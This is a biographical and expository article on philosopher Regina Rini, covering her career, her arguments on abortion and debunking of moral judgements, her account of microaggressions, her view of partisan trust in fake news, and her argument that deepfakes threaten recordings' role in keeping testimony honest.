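# Regina Rini: career and work on moral psychology, deepfakes and AI

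## Training, bioethics posts and the chair at York University

Regina Rini is a philosopher and associate professor at York University in Toronto, where she holds a Tier 2 Canada Research Chair, a federally funded research position for emerging scholars. She trained in moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements and what that shows about ethics. She then spent six years in posts at Oxford and New York University (NYU) in or near bioethics, the branch of ethics concerned with medicine and the life sciences. Much of her later work is in social epistemology, the study of how people gain or lose knowledge through one another. Readers outside philosophy departments are more likely to know her from her column in the *Times Literary Supplement* (TLS) or her writing on deepfakes, recordings made with machine learning that show people doing or saying things they never did or said.

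### From politics to the laboratory

Before turning to philosophy, Rini planned to become a legislative staffer, one of the people who negotiate laws behind the scenes, and moved to Washington for college. In *Moral Disturbances*, a 2020 interview with Richard Marshall for the website 3:16, she said she had expected policy-making to be a search for compromise among people of good faith. Studying politics taught her that campaigns ran on targeted manipulation and that much of governing was positioning for the next election. By her own account, she then overgeneralised and came to distrust moral argument as well as political argument. She remained interested in the forces that shape people's beliefs and that politicians exploit, and gradually turned to psychology and the puzzle of phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience.

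Rini's curriculum vitae (2022) lists a BA in philosophy from Georgetown University in 2004, with minors in computer science and psychology. For the next year she managed a vision laboratory in Georgetown's neuroscience department and ran its experiments in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain as an indirect measure of neural activity. She was the third of six authors on a 2007 paper in the journal *Neuron*, "Categorization training results in shape- and category-selective human neural plasticity", which tested how the brain changes when people learn to sort what they see into categories. The paper found some changes that were selective for an object's shape, regardless of its category, and others that were selective for the category itself.

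Rini had run brain scans herself before she argued with several philosophers and psychologists who used such scans to cast doubt on moral judgements. Her laboratory work lasted only one year and did not concern morality, so its importance is easy to overstate.

She started a PhD at NYU in 2005, specialising in the philosophy of cognitive science, and finished in 2011 with a dissertation on the cognitive science of moral judgement. She told Marshall that it took her most of graduate school to take moral theory seriously again. Her teachers and fellow students at NYU treated ethics as a purely conceptual inquiry, to which experiments could contribute nothing. One student opened a presentation by declaring that "everyone agrees that ethics is an a priori discipline", and nobody objected. Rini disagreed but thought she was alone until, after a couple of years, she noticed that ethicists at nearby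 Rutgers and Columbia did not share the consensus. She now thinks much of her early work was an attempt to talk her professors out of it.

### Oxford, NYU and two arguments about abortion

Rini's first post after her doctorate was a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford from 2011 to 2014, in the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics, with a junior research fellowship at Jesus College. In 2012 and 2014 she advised the UK Committee on Standards in Public Life on how findings from cognitive science might improve the conduct of public servants. She also wrote for Oxford's practical ethics blog, with one post on an American plan to map the brain's networks of neurons and another on two court cases about social media and personal identity.

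From 2014 to 2017, Rini was assistant professor and faculty fellow at the NYU Center for Bioethics, and was affiliated with the medical ethics division of NYU Langone, the university's hospital. According to her CV, she taught a lecture course in medical ethics every year, along with seminars on creating persons and on political controversy. She also supervised more than a dozen master's theses, on subjects such as vaccine exemptions, egg freezing as an employee benefit and end-of-life care.

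The two papers that best show what she did with bioethics both concern abortion. The earlier one, "Of course the baby should live" (2013), appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* during the Oxford years. It answered the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva, who had defended the permissibility of what they called "after-birth abortion", meaning the killing of newborns. Rini's reply, in the abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, is that they had run two different arguments together:

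1. A fetus and a newborn have the same moral status, so if abortion is permissible, killing a newborn is permissible too.
2. Infants are not persons in the moral sense, whatever one thinks about fetuses.

Rini held that neither argument succeeds. Someone who accepts the first argument's claim that fetuses and newborns are equals, and who is certain that killing newborns is wrong, can just as logically conclude that abortion is wrong. Blocking that reply requires independent grounds for thinking that newborns lack the standing of persons, which is the second argument. But the second argument makes no use of abortion, so the widespread acceptance of abortion doesn't make it more plausible. Its defenders have to persuade people about infants directly, which is much harder. Combining the two arguments can make a shocking view seem only a short step from a common one.

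Rini published "Abortion, Ultrasound, and Moral Persuasion" in *Philosophers' Imprint* in 2018, after moving to York, but had presented it at Oxford and at a conference in Bled, Slovenia, in June 2014. The paper is about what people who disagree over the moral status of the fetus owe each other, rather than the status itself. Her general claim is that everyone is obliged to be open to sincere moral persuasion by others, because this openness is part of a relationship in which people respect each other's agency. She admitted to Marshall that the idea sounds "cheaply pleasant" in this general form, so she chose abortion as a stress test.

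Many Americans believe that abortion is wrong, and some of them believe that ultrasound images can help others to see this. Looking at such an image is therefore one way for a woman considering an abortion to honour the general obligation. She owes this to the person trying to persuade her, not to the fetus, so she would have no such reason to look in a society where nobody was trying to persuade anybody about abortion. Opponents of abortion likewise ought to engage with the images and arguments of those who defend it. Philosophers call this kind of obligation an imperfect duty, like charity, because nobody has to fulfil it on every occasion but it is wrong never to do so. Rini allows that many women will be right to decline, given how stressful the choice can be.

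Rini flatly opposes forcing anyone to look at an image, which several US states have tried to do by law. In her view, persuasion has moral value because it treats the other person as someone who can weigh reasons. Forcing people to look destroys that value because it denies them the decision about how to engage with those reasons.

The stress test is less severe than it sounds. An imperfect duty lets the person who bears it choose when to fulfil it, so no single refusal breaches it. A woman who declines the ultrasound but hears out her opponents at a calmer time has done all that Rini asks. This makes the view humane, but also much less demanding in the very case Rini chose to show how demanding it is. The duty still rules out a settled policy of never listening to the other side, which is a real demand, though it applies more to how a person acts over a lifetime than to one decision in a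 clinic.

An image may also not count as persuasion in the relevant sense, because it can move someone without giving her a reason. An appeal that works only by stirring feeling is a strange way to respect a rational thinker. Rini does not accept that emotion necessarily distorts moral reasoning, so she can answer this objection. But readers who think it does will find the ultrasound a poor example of respectful argument, even if they accept the general obligation.

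### One chair, two names

Rini joined York University's philosophy department in July 2017, according to the university, though her CV dates the post from September. In its welcome notice, the department described her as appointed to the chair, but the Canadian government did not announce the appointment until May 2018. She rose from assistant to associate professor in July 2020.

York's pages give the chair different names. The department's report of the 2018 announcement, Rini's CV and her staff profile, York University's *Regina Rini*, all use "Philosophy of Moral and Social Cognition". The profile, which lists her courses for fall 2026, also uses "Social and Moral Cognition". The university's list of chairholders, York University's *Canada Research Chairs*, and the notice of a talk she gave in November 2023, York University's *Brownbag*, use "Social Reasoning".

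The two names most likely refer to a single chair and have both been in use almost from the start. An older version of the list already has "Social Reasoning" and gives Rini's rank as assistant professor, so York probably wrote the entry before her promotion in July 2020. The chair's first term still had about two years to run then, which makes it unlikely that York renamed the chair when that term ended. York has not said which name is official. The longer one is more likely to be the original, since the department used it when the government announced the chair.

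York University gives no end date for Rini's chair, but Tier 2 chairs last five years and a university can renew them once. A term that began in 2017 would have ended in 2022. Her York profile still names the chair alongside her courses for fall 2026, which implies a renewal. The second term should end in 2027, or in 2028 if the count starts from the announcement.

In the older list, York University describes the chair's research programme as a study of how people in democratic societies justify their social beliefs to one another. Rini draws on cognitive science and sociology to explain how public debate works now, then asks as a philosopher what would count as improving it. Her central idea is that people cannot understand their own moral and political decisions without understanding how those decisions relate to other people's. She applies this idea to one hard case in the ultrasound paper,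 and to others in her book *The Ethics of Microaggression*, on small slights that form part of an oppressive pattern, and in her papers on fake news and deepfakes.

### The column and the unfinished book

Rini treats writing for the public as part of her work. Since 2020 she has written "The Morals of the Story", a monthly TLS column of short essays on ethics in the news, and by November 2022 she had published more than thirty. In May 2019 the TLS published her essay on immortality, "The Last Mortals", which won the 2018 Marc Sanders Prize for Public Philosophy. She was runner-up for the 2016 prize with an essay on robots.

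Rini has also asked what this sort of writing can achieve. In *What became of the public philosopher?*, a lecture in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025-26 centenary series, she starts from the fact that a century ago John Dewey, Bertrand Russell and Susan Stebbing were public figures whom newspapers and governments consulted on matters far outside their research. No philosopher in the English-speaking world has had that stature for decades. She considers familiar explanations, including changes in what philosophers work on, political interference and the prestige of science. She then suggests a more cheerful one, that Dewey's generation succeeded in making philosophy something anyone could aspire to do, and a public that can do its own philosophy doesn't need philosophers to advise it on everything. This theory is convenient for a columnist, who can be useful without Dewey's stature.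 It is also hard to test, since the decline of the public philosopher would look much the same if the public had simply lost interest.

Her recorded academic output has been smaller since the 2022 CV. PhilArchive dates one journal article after that year, "Doing your own research and other impossible acts of epistemic superheroism", written with Andrew Buzzell, though it had already appeared online in 2022. The archive also holds two newer manuscripts, both on artificial intelligence. Such archives can lag behind an author's journal placements, so the list is weak evidence of a slowdown, and she has also given lectures. In October 2024, in McGill University's *Jarislowsky Chair Lecture Series*, she argued that philosophers who attribute science denial to popular ignorance evade its rational core.

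In 2020 Rini told Marshall that she had just begun a book about sincere public disagreement in democratic culture and the danger that social media poses to it. When she became an affiliated fellow at the University of Southern California in 2021, the Conceptual Foundations of Conflict Project's *New Affiliated Faculty Fellow* described a book on the effects of social media on democratic society. Her CV of November 2022 lists the book as in progress under the title *Alone in the Light: How the Enlightenment Made Us Unfit for Democracy*. A year later, York's talk notice said she was writing about certainty and doubt in political life.

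The most recent record is of an August 2025 talk, listed in the Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Previous Events* as "A Mirage of a Trustless Society". The abstract, in the institute's *The mirage of a trustless society*, describes the talk as a chapter of a book about the power and danger of relying on others for knowledge, but doesn't give the book's title. The chapter revives the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's will. It uses the fraudsters Bernie Madoff and Sam Bankman-Fried to show that trust is both dangerous and indispensable. Rini calls the trust-free financial system promised in Bitcoin's founding document a mirage. She says the same of theories of knowledge that try to exclude moral questions, because people eventually have to judge one another's character.

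This may well be *Alone in the Light* under another description, since a book about how the Enlightenment taught people to think alone could reasonably include a chapter on why people cannot do so. It may equally be a different book that grew out of the first. PhilArchive has no entry for either.

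## Moral psychology and the ethics of everyday slights

In most of her early papers, Rini asks whether learning what causes our moral judgements gives us a reason to change them. The question comes up whenever somebody argues that a moral conviction deserves less trust because it came from an evolved reflex or a strict upbringing. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

Rini began by rejecting both the view that psychology is irrelevant to moral reflection and the view that psychology can replace it, according to the PhilArchive abstract of "Making Psychology Normatively Significant" (2013). As she later explained to Marshall, a moral claim is a demand on other people's freedom. If you learn that your judgement comes from a quirk of your own mind that they don't share, you have a reason to press the demand less hard. Debunkers want to show that you have a reason to drop it, but the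 quirk alone doesn't give you one.

### Greene and the trolley

Her usual example is the work of Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist who studied how people respond to trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can turn a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Many people would turn the switch but refuse to push, although both acts kill one person to save five.

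Deontological ethics, the duty-based tradition associated with Kant, can defend the refusal, because it holds that some ways of achieving the best outcome are wrong, such as treating a person as an object. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have more trouble with it. Greene's brain-imaging studies, which began around 2000, seemed to favour the consequentialists. In Examining Ethics' *Why Moral Psychology is Disturbing*, a 2022 podcast interview, Rini traces his case from the brain to the moral conclusion, roughly as follows:

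1. The refusal to push comes from an evolutionarily old part of the brain, which reacts to harming someone at close quarters but not to harming someone at a distance through machinery.
2. Whether the harm happens at close quarters or through machinery makes no moral difference, so a reaction that depends on it does not track moral truth.
3. The refusal to push therefore gives us no good reason to believe that pushing is wrong.

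Rini has Kantian intuitions herself and thinks the psychology is less clear than Greene suggests. She is willing to grant the first premise anyway, because her main objection is to the second.

### The regress challenge

Greene's claim that closeness is morally irrelevant is a moral claim, so he needs moral judgements to support it and cannot prove it with brain scans. In "Debunking Debunking" (2016), in a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Debunking Arguments*, Rini writes of the claim that a process fails to track moral truth: "We cannot say this without making some moral judgments ourselves." She compares the task to finding out whether a cat can recognise spiders. We might watch whether it pounces on spiders and ignores balls of dust, but only if we can tell spiders from dust ourselves.

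The judgements that support the second premise have psychological causes too. If they resemble the judgements under attack, the debunker has some reason to doubt them, just as someone who finds she has misperceived one thing has reason to check what else she has seen. To check them, the debunker must find out what caused them and decide whether those causes track moral truth. That decision requires further moral judgements, which have causes of their own. Rini concludes that the debunker never gets suitable grounds for the argument.

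The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already seen that this regress threatens psychological arguments against morality as a whole. He thought psychology might still discredit particular judgements, perhaps to settle a disagreement. Rini's contribution was to argue that these selective arguments face the same regress.

The philosopher Shang Long Yeo published the fullest objection in 2020, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*. Yeo tests the challenge on another of Rini's targets. Liao and colleagues (2012) had asked people about the Loop case, in which the side track curves back to the main one, so the trolley would still kill the five if nobody were standing on the side track. People's answers depended on whether they read Loop first or after another trolley case. If this difference wasn't due to learning, it suggests that their intuitions about Loop are unreliable.

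This debunking argument needs the premise that moral truth doesn't depend on the order in which someone reads about cases. Rini thinks we believe this only because we have generalised from particular moral judgements. Yeo thinks we can see it directly from what morality is, and he adapts her cat example to show how. In his version, one box holds a spider and another holds a ball of dust, but we don't know which is which. If the cat always pounces when it sees a spider, but pounces on each box about half the time, it is bad at telling spiders from dust. We can work this out without identifying the spider, provided we know that the contents never switch places.

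Rini had anticipated this appeal to the nature of morality, and replied that, as a purely conceptual matter, moral truth could depend on the order of cases. Some pairs of statements about what would have happened, for example, seem true in one order but not in the other. Yeo answers that people don't treat the premise like an ordinary generalisation. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters will reconsider that belief after meeting a good counterexample, but someone who finds that a moral judgement changes with the order of cases will discard the judgement rather than reconsider the premise.

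Yeo adds that even if the premise rests on particular judgements, the debunker can choose ones that pass the test. Wiegmann and colleagues (2012), for example, found that judgements about pushing the man off the bridge stay the same whatever order the cases are presented in. Rini had written that there was no evidence of a process that could justify itself in this way, but Yeo has found some, at least for order effects.

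Yeo also argues that a regress would weaken a debunking argument without destroying it. Suppose we become more justified in believing the premise, by 0.1 on some scale. Our justification for trusting the Loop intuition then falls by 0.1 × D, where D is the strength of the debunking argument. Doubt spreads to the judgements that support the premise, which lose 0.1 × D × S, where S measures how far doubt about the intuition carries over to them. The premise in turn loses 0.1 × D × S × B, where B is the strength of the support they give it. D, S and B all lie between 0 and 1, so the premise keeps

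0.1 − (0.1 × D × S × B)

and loses the whole gain only if all three equal 1. If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, it keeps 0.065. The calculation is less damaging to Rini than it looks, because it assumes that the premise can gain some justification in the first place, which she denies.

Yeo is more convincing about order effects, since hardly anyone thinks that right and wrong depend on what you read first. Greene's second premise is much more contentious. A Kantian can reply that pushing the man is wrong because it uses his body to stop the trolley, not because the pusher is close to him. Yeo accepts that a debunking argument may fail when it relies on controversial judgements, and he notes that Kumar and Campbell make this objection to Greene.

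This brings the two sides closer than their titles suggest. Rini told Marshall that science can identify good moral reasoning if people already agree on what counts as good, and Yeo's best example fits that description. Rini's challenge holds up best against using psychology to defeat an opponent who doesn't share your standards, which is the use that worries her most.

### Why the findings still unsettle people

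The psychological findings behind debunking arguments are uncomfortable even though the arguments often fail. In "Why Moral Psychology is Disturbing" (2017), Rini calls this discomfort doxastic embarrassment, the feeling of learning that you don't make moral judgements the way you thought you did.

One common explanation is that we like to think we are in conscious control and dislike finding out that we judge automatically. In the Examining Ethics interview, Rini replies that automatic judgement is often admirable. Aristotle thought of virtue as a habit of acting well without having to deliberate. Bernard Williams described a man who pauses to ask whether morality permits him to save his drowning wife before a stranger, and said that the man has "one thought too many".

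Another explanation for the discomfort is that the findings show our judgements to be unreliable guides to moral truth. But Charles Stevenson and Friedrich Nietzsche, whom Rini reads as not believing in independent moral truth, admitted to feeling it too. So unreliability can't be the whole explanation, though it may be most of it for people who do believe in moral truth.

Rini herself argues that the findings reveal a divided agent. She borrows from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard the idea that agency combines autonomy and efficacy. A choice is autonomous when it comes from something that is really part of you, such as a considered judgement or a settled habit, and efficacious when it changes the world as you intended. Suppose a car is about to hit your friend and you step back without thinking. A psychologist later shows that you have resented this friend for years. Nobody drugged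 or hypnotised you, and the resentment is as much yours as the friendship. You have discovered that you have a second set of values, which can determine what you do even when the stakes are high.

The resentment example is convincing, but it applies less well to the trolley problem. Resentment is recognisably a value, if an ugly one, while a reflex against harming people at close range looks more like a glitch. A Kantian who learns about the reflex may worry less about a rival self than about having mistaken a glitch for a principle, which is close to the worry about unreliability.

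Rini does not think embarrassment obliges anyone to change their mind. A man might adopt a moral position only to spite an enemy, forget why, and become a kinder person by living up to it. If he later remembered, he could reasonably keep the position. She is also unsure whether people should try to become unified. The philosopher Nic Bommarito pointed out to her that some Buddhists regard the single self as a harmful illusion. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn consciously believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but protects him on impulse. The impulse is right, so a rule of siding with the conscious self would have led him to do the wrong thing.

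### Looking away from causes

Rini's third reply to the debunkers depends on Kant's idea of autonomy. For Kant, people are autonomous when they govern their choices by reasons they accept, and not by mere impulse or command. For example, someone acts autonomously when she keeps a promise because she sees that she owes it to a friend, and not only because she fears punishment. To decide for a reason, she has to treat that reason as settling the matter, which she can hardly do while also regarding her decision as the predictable result of her upbringing.

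In *Contingency inattention*, Rini (2020) describes an antinomy, a conflict between two claims that both seem undeniable: we experience morality as necessarily binding on us, yet we know that every moral belief comes from a history that could have gone differently. Many Kantians respond that we must take up a standpoint from which we are more than products of causes. Rini agrees, but argues that nobody can take it up alone.

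She models the solution on what the sociologist Erving Goffman called civil inattention, the courtesy by which strangers in a lift notice one another and then look away. She calls a similar courtesy about the causes of our choices contingency inattention. We all know that one another's convictions have accidental origins, but we pay these origins very little attention and ask each other for reasons. Rini described it to Marshall as a lifelong game of pretending not to be "the universe's wind-up toys", which works only because everyone plays. Someone who answers an opponent's moral argument by explaining it away has stopped playing with that person. Rini regards this as a kind of disloyalty, and so a moral wrong as well as the logical mistake she had identified in 2016.

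Under this rule, people may use psychology to examine their own convictions, much as they might in therapy, but should almost never use it in an argument with someone else. Rini's later argument about chatbots relies on the same view of autonomy.

Marshall asked whether all this concedes Nietzsche's point that we aren't really moral agents. Rini called it probably the hardest question in philosophy and said she didn't know the answer. A more practical difficulty arises if a manager gives sincere reasons for each promotion and every promotion goes to a man. A colleague who suspects bias is asking about causes, and it would be strange to accuse her of disloyalty. Rini can reply that the courtesy allows a little attention to causes, and that it covers moral disagreements, not every decision. But it is still uncomfortable that a practice meant to show respect could also protect prejudice. People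 on the receiving end of everyday slights face this problem all the time, because they often have to wonder what lay behind a remark.

### What makes a slight a microaggression

A microaggression is, roughly, a small insult that does disproportionate harm because it belongs to an oppressive pattern. A standard example is asking a member of an ethnic minority where she is "really" from. Sceptics reply that such remarks do little damage and that offence is subjective. According to New Books Network's *The Ethics of Microaggression*, Rini takes this position seriously in her 2021 book of the same title.

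In *Microaggression*, McClure and Rini (2020) sort existing definitions of microaggression by whether they focus on the motives of the person responsible, the victim's experience, or the act's role in an oppressive social structure. In her book, Rini focuses on the victim's experience, defining a microaggression as an act that a member of an oppressed group perceives as "possibly but not certainly instantiating oppression".

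Rini includes "possibly" to keep the definition from becoming wildly subjective. She treats oppression as an objective matter of entrenched social processes, and not every remark has a possible connection to it. She also assumes that oppressed people are generally good at recognising how oppression works. "Not certainly" separates microaggressions from overt bigotry. The uncertainty is also one way a single remark can do harm, because a victim who can't tell whether she has met with prejudice may begin to doubt her own judgement.

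Rini also argues in *The Ethics of Microaggression* that a pattern of slights does considerable damage over time by reminding members of marginalised groups how precarious their position is. She therefore thinks "grow a thicker skin" is bad advice. It might suit someone who faces random rudeness, but microaggressions happen to the same people repeatedly, and ignoring them lets the pattern continue.

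Blame is harder to assign, because nearly everyone commits microaggressions and many people do so without meaning to. If blame had to match the malice behind an act, or the harm that one act does alone, offenders would deserve hardly any, even if their victims suffered greatly in total. Rini takes a forward-looking approach instead. Her CV lists a series of talks from 2019 to 2021 on forward-looking responsibility for microaggression, and the book discusses proleptic blame, which treats people as if they already cared about a reason in the hope that they will come to care about it. Such blame makes sense even when the offender meant well, because it aims to change future behavior.

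Rini does not think victims are wrong to be angry. She told Marshall that they may sometimes achieve more by hiding their anger, though she admits this is unfair. At other times, she said, well-directed anger is very effective. Her advice is tactical, and it leaves victims with much of the work of reforming the people who offended them.

### Does a microaggression have to be ambiguous?

Critics have objected more to Rini's definition than to her advice. Brunning (2024), in *Microaggression and ambiguous experience*, imagines that Mark asks his colleague Sarah where she is really from. Sarah knows exactly how this question helps to marginalise people like her. Rini's account implies that Sarah has not suffered a microaggression, because she has no doubt that the question is an instance of oppression. Mark isn't an overt bigot either, so we would have no good name for what he did.

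The definition also has the odd result that a remark seems to stop being a microaggression if a friend explains it to the victim and removes her doubt. Tiredness can also change whether a remark counts, by making someone unsure about a slur that she would normally recognise at once. Brunning adds that we would expect an apology from Mark to address what his question implied, and that it would be odd for him to apologise for causing uncertainty.

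Brunning prefers a structural account, on which an act counts as a microaggression because of its part in oppression, regardless of how the victim sees it. Rini already answers that view in the book. A structural account implies that victims can be wrong about whether they have suffered a microaggression, and Rini is "hesitant to overrule their judgment" when they insist that nothing is wrong. She says that, as a white woman, she is in no position to tell a Black woman who enjoys strangers asking to touch her hair that she has misunderstood the situation.

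Brunning responds that tact about what to say shouldn't determine what is true. You might decide not to tell a stranger that someone made a rude gesture behind his back, but the gesture was still rude. Other Black women may also have the standing, which Rini lacks, to raise the matter.

Rini can partly answer Brunning's objection, because Sarah may know what such questions usually do and still be unsure whether this one, from this colleague, did the same. Many cases that seem clear would then be ambiguous. But some victims have no doubt even about the particular remark, and for them the objection succeeds. Brunning accepts that uncertainty can be harmful and can make a microaggression worse, so Rini could drop ambiguity from the definition and keep most of what she says about the damage it does.

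Other critics want to go back to motives. *Microaggressions in everyday life* (2024), an article in the *Southern Journal of Philosophy*, defends the conventional view that a microaggression must come from prejudiced aggression, conscious or not. It adds that people wrongly suspected of such aggression sometimes still deserve blame for failing to signal respect. That would give a victim some grounds for complaint without having to determine what the speaker was thinking, which is much of what Rini wanted from her definition.

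## From fake news to deepfakes

Rini objects to explaining away an opponent's moral convictions, because that means no longer treating the opponent as someone with reasons. She is similarly unwilling to dismiss everyone who believes a false news story as lazy or gullible. In *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, Rini (2017) argues that trusting people on your own political side can be consistent with intellectual virtue. Her remedy for fake news therefore involves changing institutions, such as social media platforms, as well as individual habits.

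The argument starts from testimony, which in philosophy means any case of learning something because someone says it. Nobody can do all their own science or map every distant city, so we learn most of what we know this way and constantly have to decide whom to believe.

### Trusting your own side

Rini told Marshall that partisanship is a reasonable rule of thumb for judging how reliable someone is. Psychologists have found that listeners look for signs of competence and goodwill in a speaker. People who share your politics are likely to share some of your interests, so they have less reason to mislead you. But when everyone follows this rule, a few rounds of sorting leave people in hostile echo chambers where rumours spread and nobody is held accountable for them. Fake news makers design their stories to exploit this.

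In *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, Millar (2023) adopts Rini's term "partisan epistemology" but denies that the false beliefs this practice produces are typically rational. He agrees that relying on your own side is generally a sensible way to find the truth, but thinks people go wrong by giving shared politics too much weight when better sources are available. He cites a 2013 experiment by Druckman and colleagues, who gave people a strong argument on one side of a policy question and a weak one on the other. Without party labels, people moved towards the side with the stronger argument. When they heard that their own party's members of Congress backed the other side, they moved towards that side instead.

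Rini claims only that some partisan trust is virtuous, so she and Millar could both be right about different people. They disagree mainly about what an ordinary reader could have done instead. The experiment favours Millar, because its participants saw the better argument and still followed their party. But Rini has in mind someone scrolling through a feed to keep up with relatives, who rarely sees a false story next to a good rebuttal.

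Social media also makes it unclear whether anyone is vouching for a story. Someone who passes on a rumour over drinks puts her reputation behind it. In *How to Fix Fake News*, an essay for *The New York Times*, Rini (2018) points out that sharing a post carries no such clear commitment. After Donald Trump retweeted fake statistics about race and crime, he told Fox News, "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me." Users know that people share things without checking them, yet many still believe what their friends share, so a story can gain the credibility of testimony without anyone taking responsibility for it.

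Reputation can't easily correct this, because people have hundreds of online contacts and barely know many of them. By the time a story turns out to be false, readers have probably forgotten who posted it. Facebook was already warning users who tried to share a story that independent fact-checkers had disputed, but it let them share it anyway. Rini proposed that Facebook count how often each user did this and display the result as a coloured dot beside the user's name: green for rarely, yellow for sometimes and red for often. Facebook would not suppress anyone's posts, but users would have a reason to protect a green dot, as they do a good reputation offline.

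The dot would inform only readers who trust the fact-checkers. Facebook drew them from across the political spectrum, which helps, but a committed partisan might still see a red dot as a sign of courage because, on Rini's account, he has what seems to him a reasonable ground for discounting people on the other side. Her remedy needs an authority that both sides accept, and the echo chambers she describes make one hard to find.

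### From text to video

Coloured dots might help people remember who spread a falsehood, but somebody first has to establish that it was false. In her work on deepfakes, Rini turned to the role of recordings in establishing what is true or false. She told Zan Boag in an interview for *New Philosopher* magazine that she learned about deepfakes in early 2018 from Leah Cohen, a former graduate student working with her on disinformation. A few months earlier, an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" had posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses added by machine learning.

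Rini presented her ideas that year at a conference in Cologne called "Fake Knowledge", and wrote about deepfakes for *The New York Times* in June 2019. By then Rini (2019) was also circulating a draft of her deepfakes paper, which was under review at a journal. She knew of no other work on the subject by a philosopher. *Philosophers' Imprint* published the final version in August 2020. She and Cohen had begun with the harm that deepfakes do to the people in them, but their joint paper on that came out later, in July 2022.

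### The tape in the Oval Office

People who tell us something imply that they mean it and know what they are talking about. Those who repeatedly break these norms of sincerity and competence get a reputation as liars or idiots. Trump's former lawyer, who admitted spreading falsehoods for his client, gave Congress an example of both in 2019. He called himself "a fool" when a congressman noted that he had called Trump a cheat and asked what he would call himself.

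In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings help to enforce both norms, a role she calls the epistemic backstop. Her best-known example is Richard Nixon, who in 1974 denied for months that he had known in advance about the Watergate cover-up, while his aides publicly vouched for him. But he had secretly installed a recording system in the Oval Office. After a long legal struggle, he handed over a June 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Supporters who had repeated his denials felt betrayed, and he resigned within weeks. Rini calls this kind of after-the-fact check acute correction.

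Rini thinks recordings do even more good through what she calls passive regulation, by making people careful before they speak. In 2017 Trump fired the FBI director, James Comey, who said this was retaliation for refusing to help suppress an investigation into Russian election interference. Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations. Comey and the press called for him to release any tapes, and a month later Trump admitted that he had made none. Rini argues that the threat supported Comey's story. An FBI director would certainly have known about Nixon's tapes, so Comey knew he might have been recorded and had a strong reason to tell the truth about what was said.

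Rini's argument depends mostly on passive regulation, which is the part with the least evidence. She suspects that people lie less than they did before recording became widespread, but she offers no measurement, and Comey might have told the truth anyway. Nixon is an awkward case for her because he lied for months even though he had installed the recorder himself. Perhaps speakers are careful because they fear that someone else has the tape. That explanation fits a street full of strangers with phones better than a president's office, and Rini allows that the backstop may cover only public events.

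If Nixon had claimed in 1974 that his enemies forged the tape, hardly anyone would have believed him. In 2017, however, researchers at Princeton and Adobe presented VoCo, a program that lets users change what a speaker says on a recording by editing the transcript. Rini imagines that late in the 2020 campaign, a tape appears on which Trump seems to collude with Russian agents, and Trump insists it is a deepfake. She is no fan of his, but says she would have serious doubts about the tape.

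Rini calls such a public dispute a backstop crisis. It does damage whether or not the recording is real, because everyone learns that a seemingly decisive recording can reasonably be challenged. After several such crises, recordings may no longer be able to correct what people say. Speakers would then have less reason to be careful, since they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend.

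Rini uses a distinction from the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor to explain why recordings have had so much authority. Looking at a photograph gives us knowledge in much the way that seeing does, while looking at a painting is more like being told. In a Berlin museum, Rini once saw Leo von Klenze's painting of a ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily, which she had visited, and felt that something was wrong with it. A photograph later showed her that the painter had chosen an impossible viewing angle. The photograph settled the matter because it depended much less on anyone's artistic choices. If videos become as easy to invent as paintings, they will be only as reliable as the people who make them, and they will have no special power to check other testimony.

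Don Fallis offers a rival account, on which deepfakes do harm by reducing how much information a video carries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tape like Nixon's would surface in half of the cases where a president had given such an order and in 1% of the cases where he hadn't. Hearing the tape then favours guilt by 50 to 1. If easy forgery raises the second figure to 25%, the same tape favours guilt by only 2 to 1. On this account, the harm depends on how common convincing fakes are. Rini is more concerned with what people come to expect of one another. A few famous fakes could start the decline she fears even if nearly every video remained genuine.

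Nixon's tape also suggests a limit to her worry. His own machine recorded it and he handed it over himself, so a claim that his enemies had forged it would have been weak even if VoCo had existed. People have always trusted a recording partly because they knew where it came from, so recordings with a well-documented history could remain credible even if fakes became common.

Recordings made by strangers are the most vulnerable. Rini told Boag that courts may come to require a digital chain of custody, a record of how and when someone made a file and who has had access to it since. Bystanders who film police violence on their phones will rarely be able to provide one, although their videos have persuaded a reluctant public that such violence happens. She also does not want a government or a single company to decide which recordings count as trustworthy, because anyone with bad intentions would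 then try to control that institution.

### Haven't we been here before?

People have faked photographs for over a century. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies that two girls in Yorkshire had staged with cardboard drawings, and Stalin's retouchers removed comrades who had fallen out of favor from official photographs. Photoshop later made such fakery easier. Yet we still mostly believe one another, so we might expect to adapt to deepfakes too.

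Rini replies that moving images grip us more than still ones, and that machine learning lets propagandists flood the public with conflicting videos until people give up trying to work out what is true. She also points out that forgers will be able to answer challenges quickly. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the cameras present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. The second video was convincing because nobody thought anyone could fake a matching one overnight.

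Rini's most interesting reply is that Photoshop did little harm to trust because video had already taken over as the backstop. When a photograph looks suspicious, people ask for the footage. This also gives some grounds for hope, because if video could take over from photographs without most people noticing, something else, such as documented chains of custody, might take over from video. She answers that the change could be sudden and that nobody alive has practice living without recordings. People might become too credulous or too suspicious while they learn. Her answer is a strong argument for preparing, but it gives less reason to expect trust to collapse.

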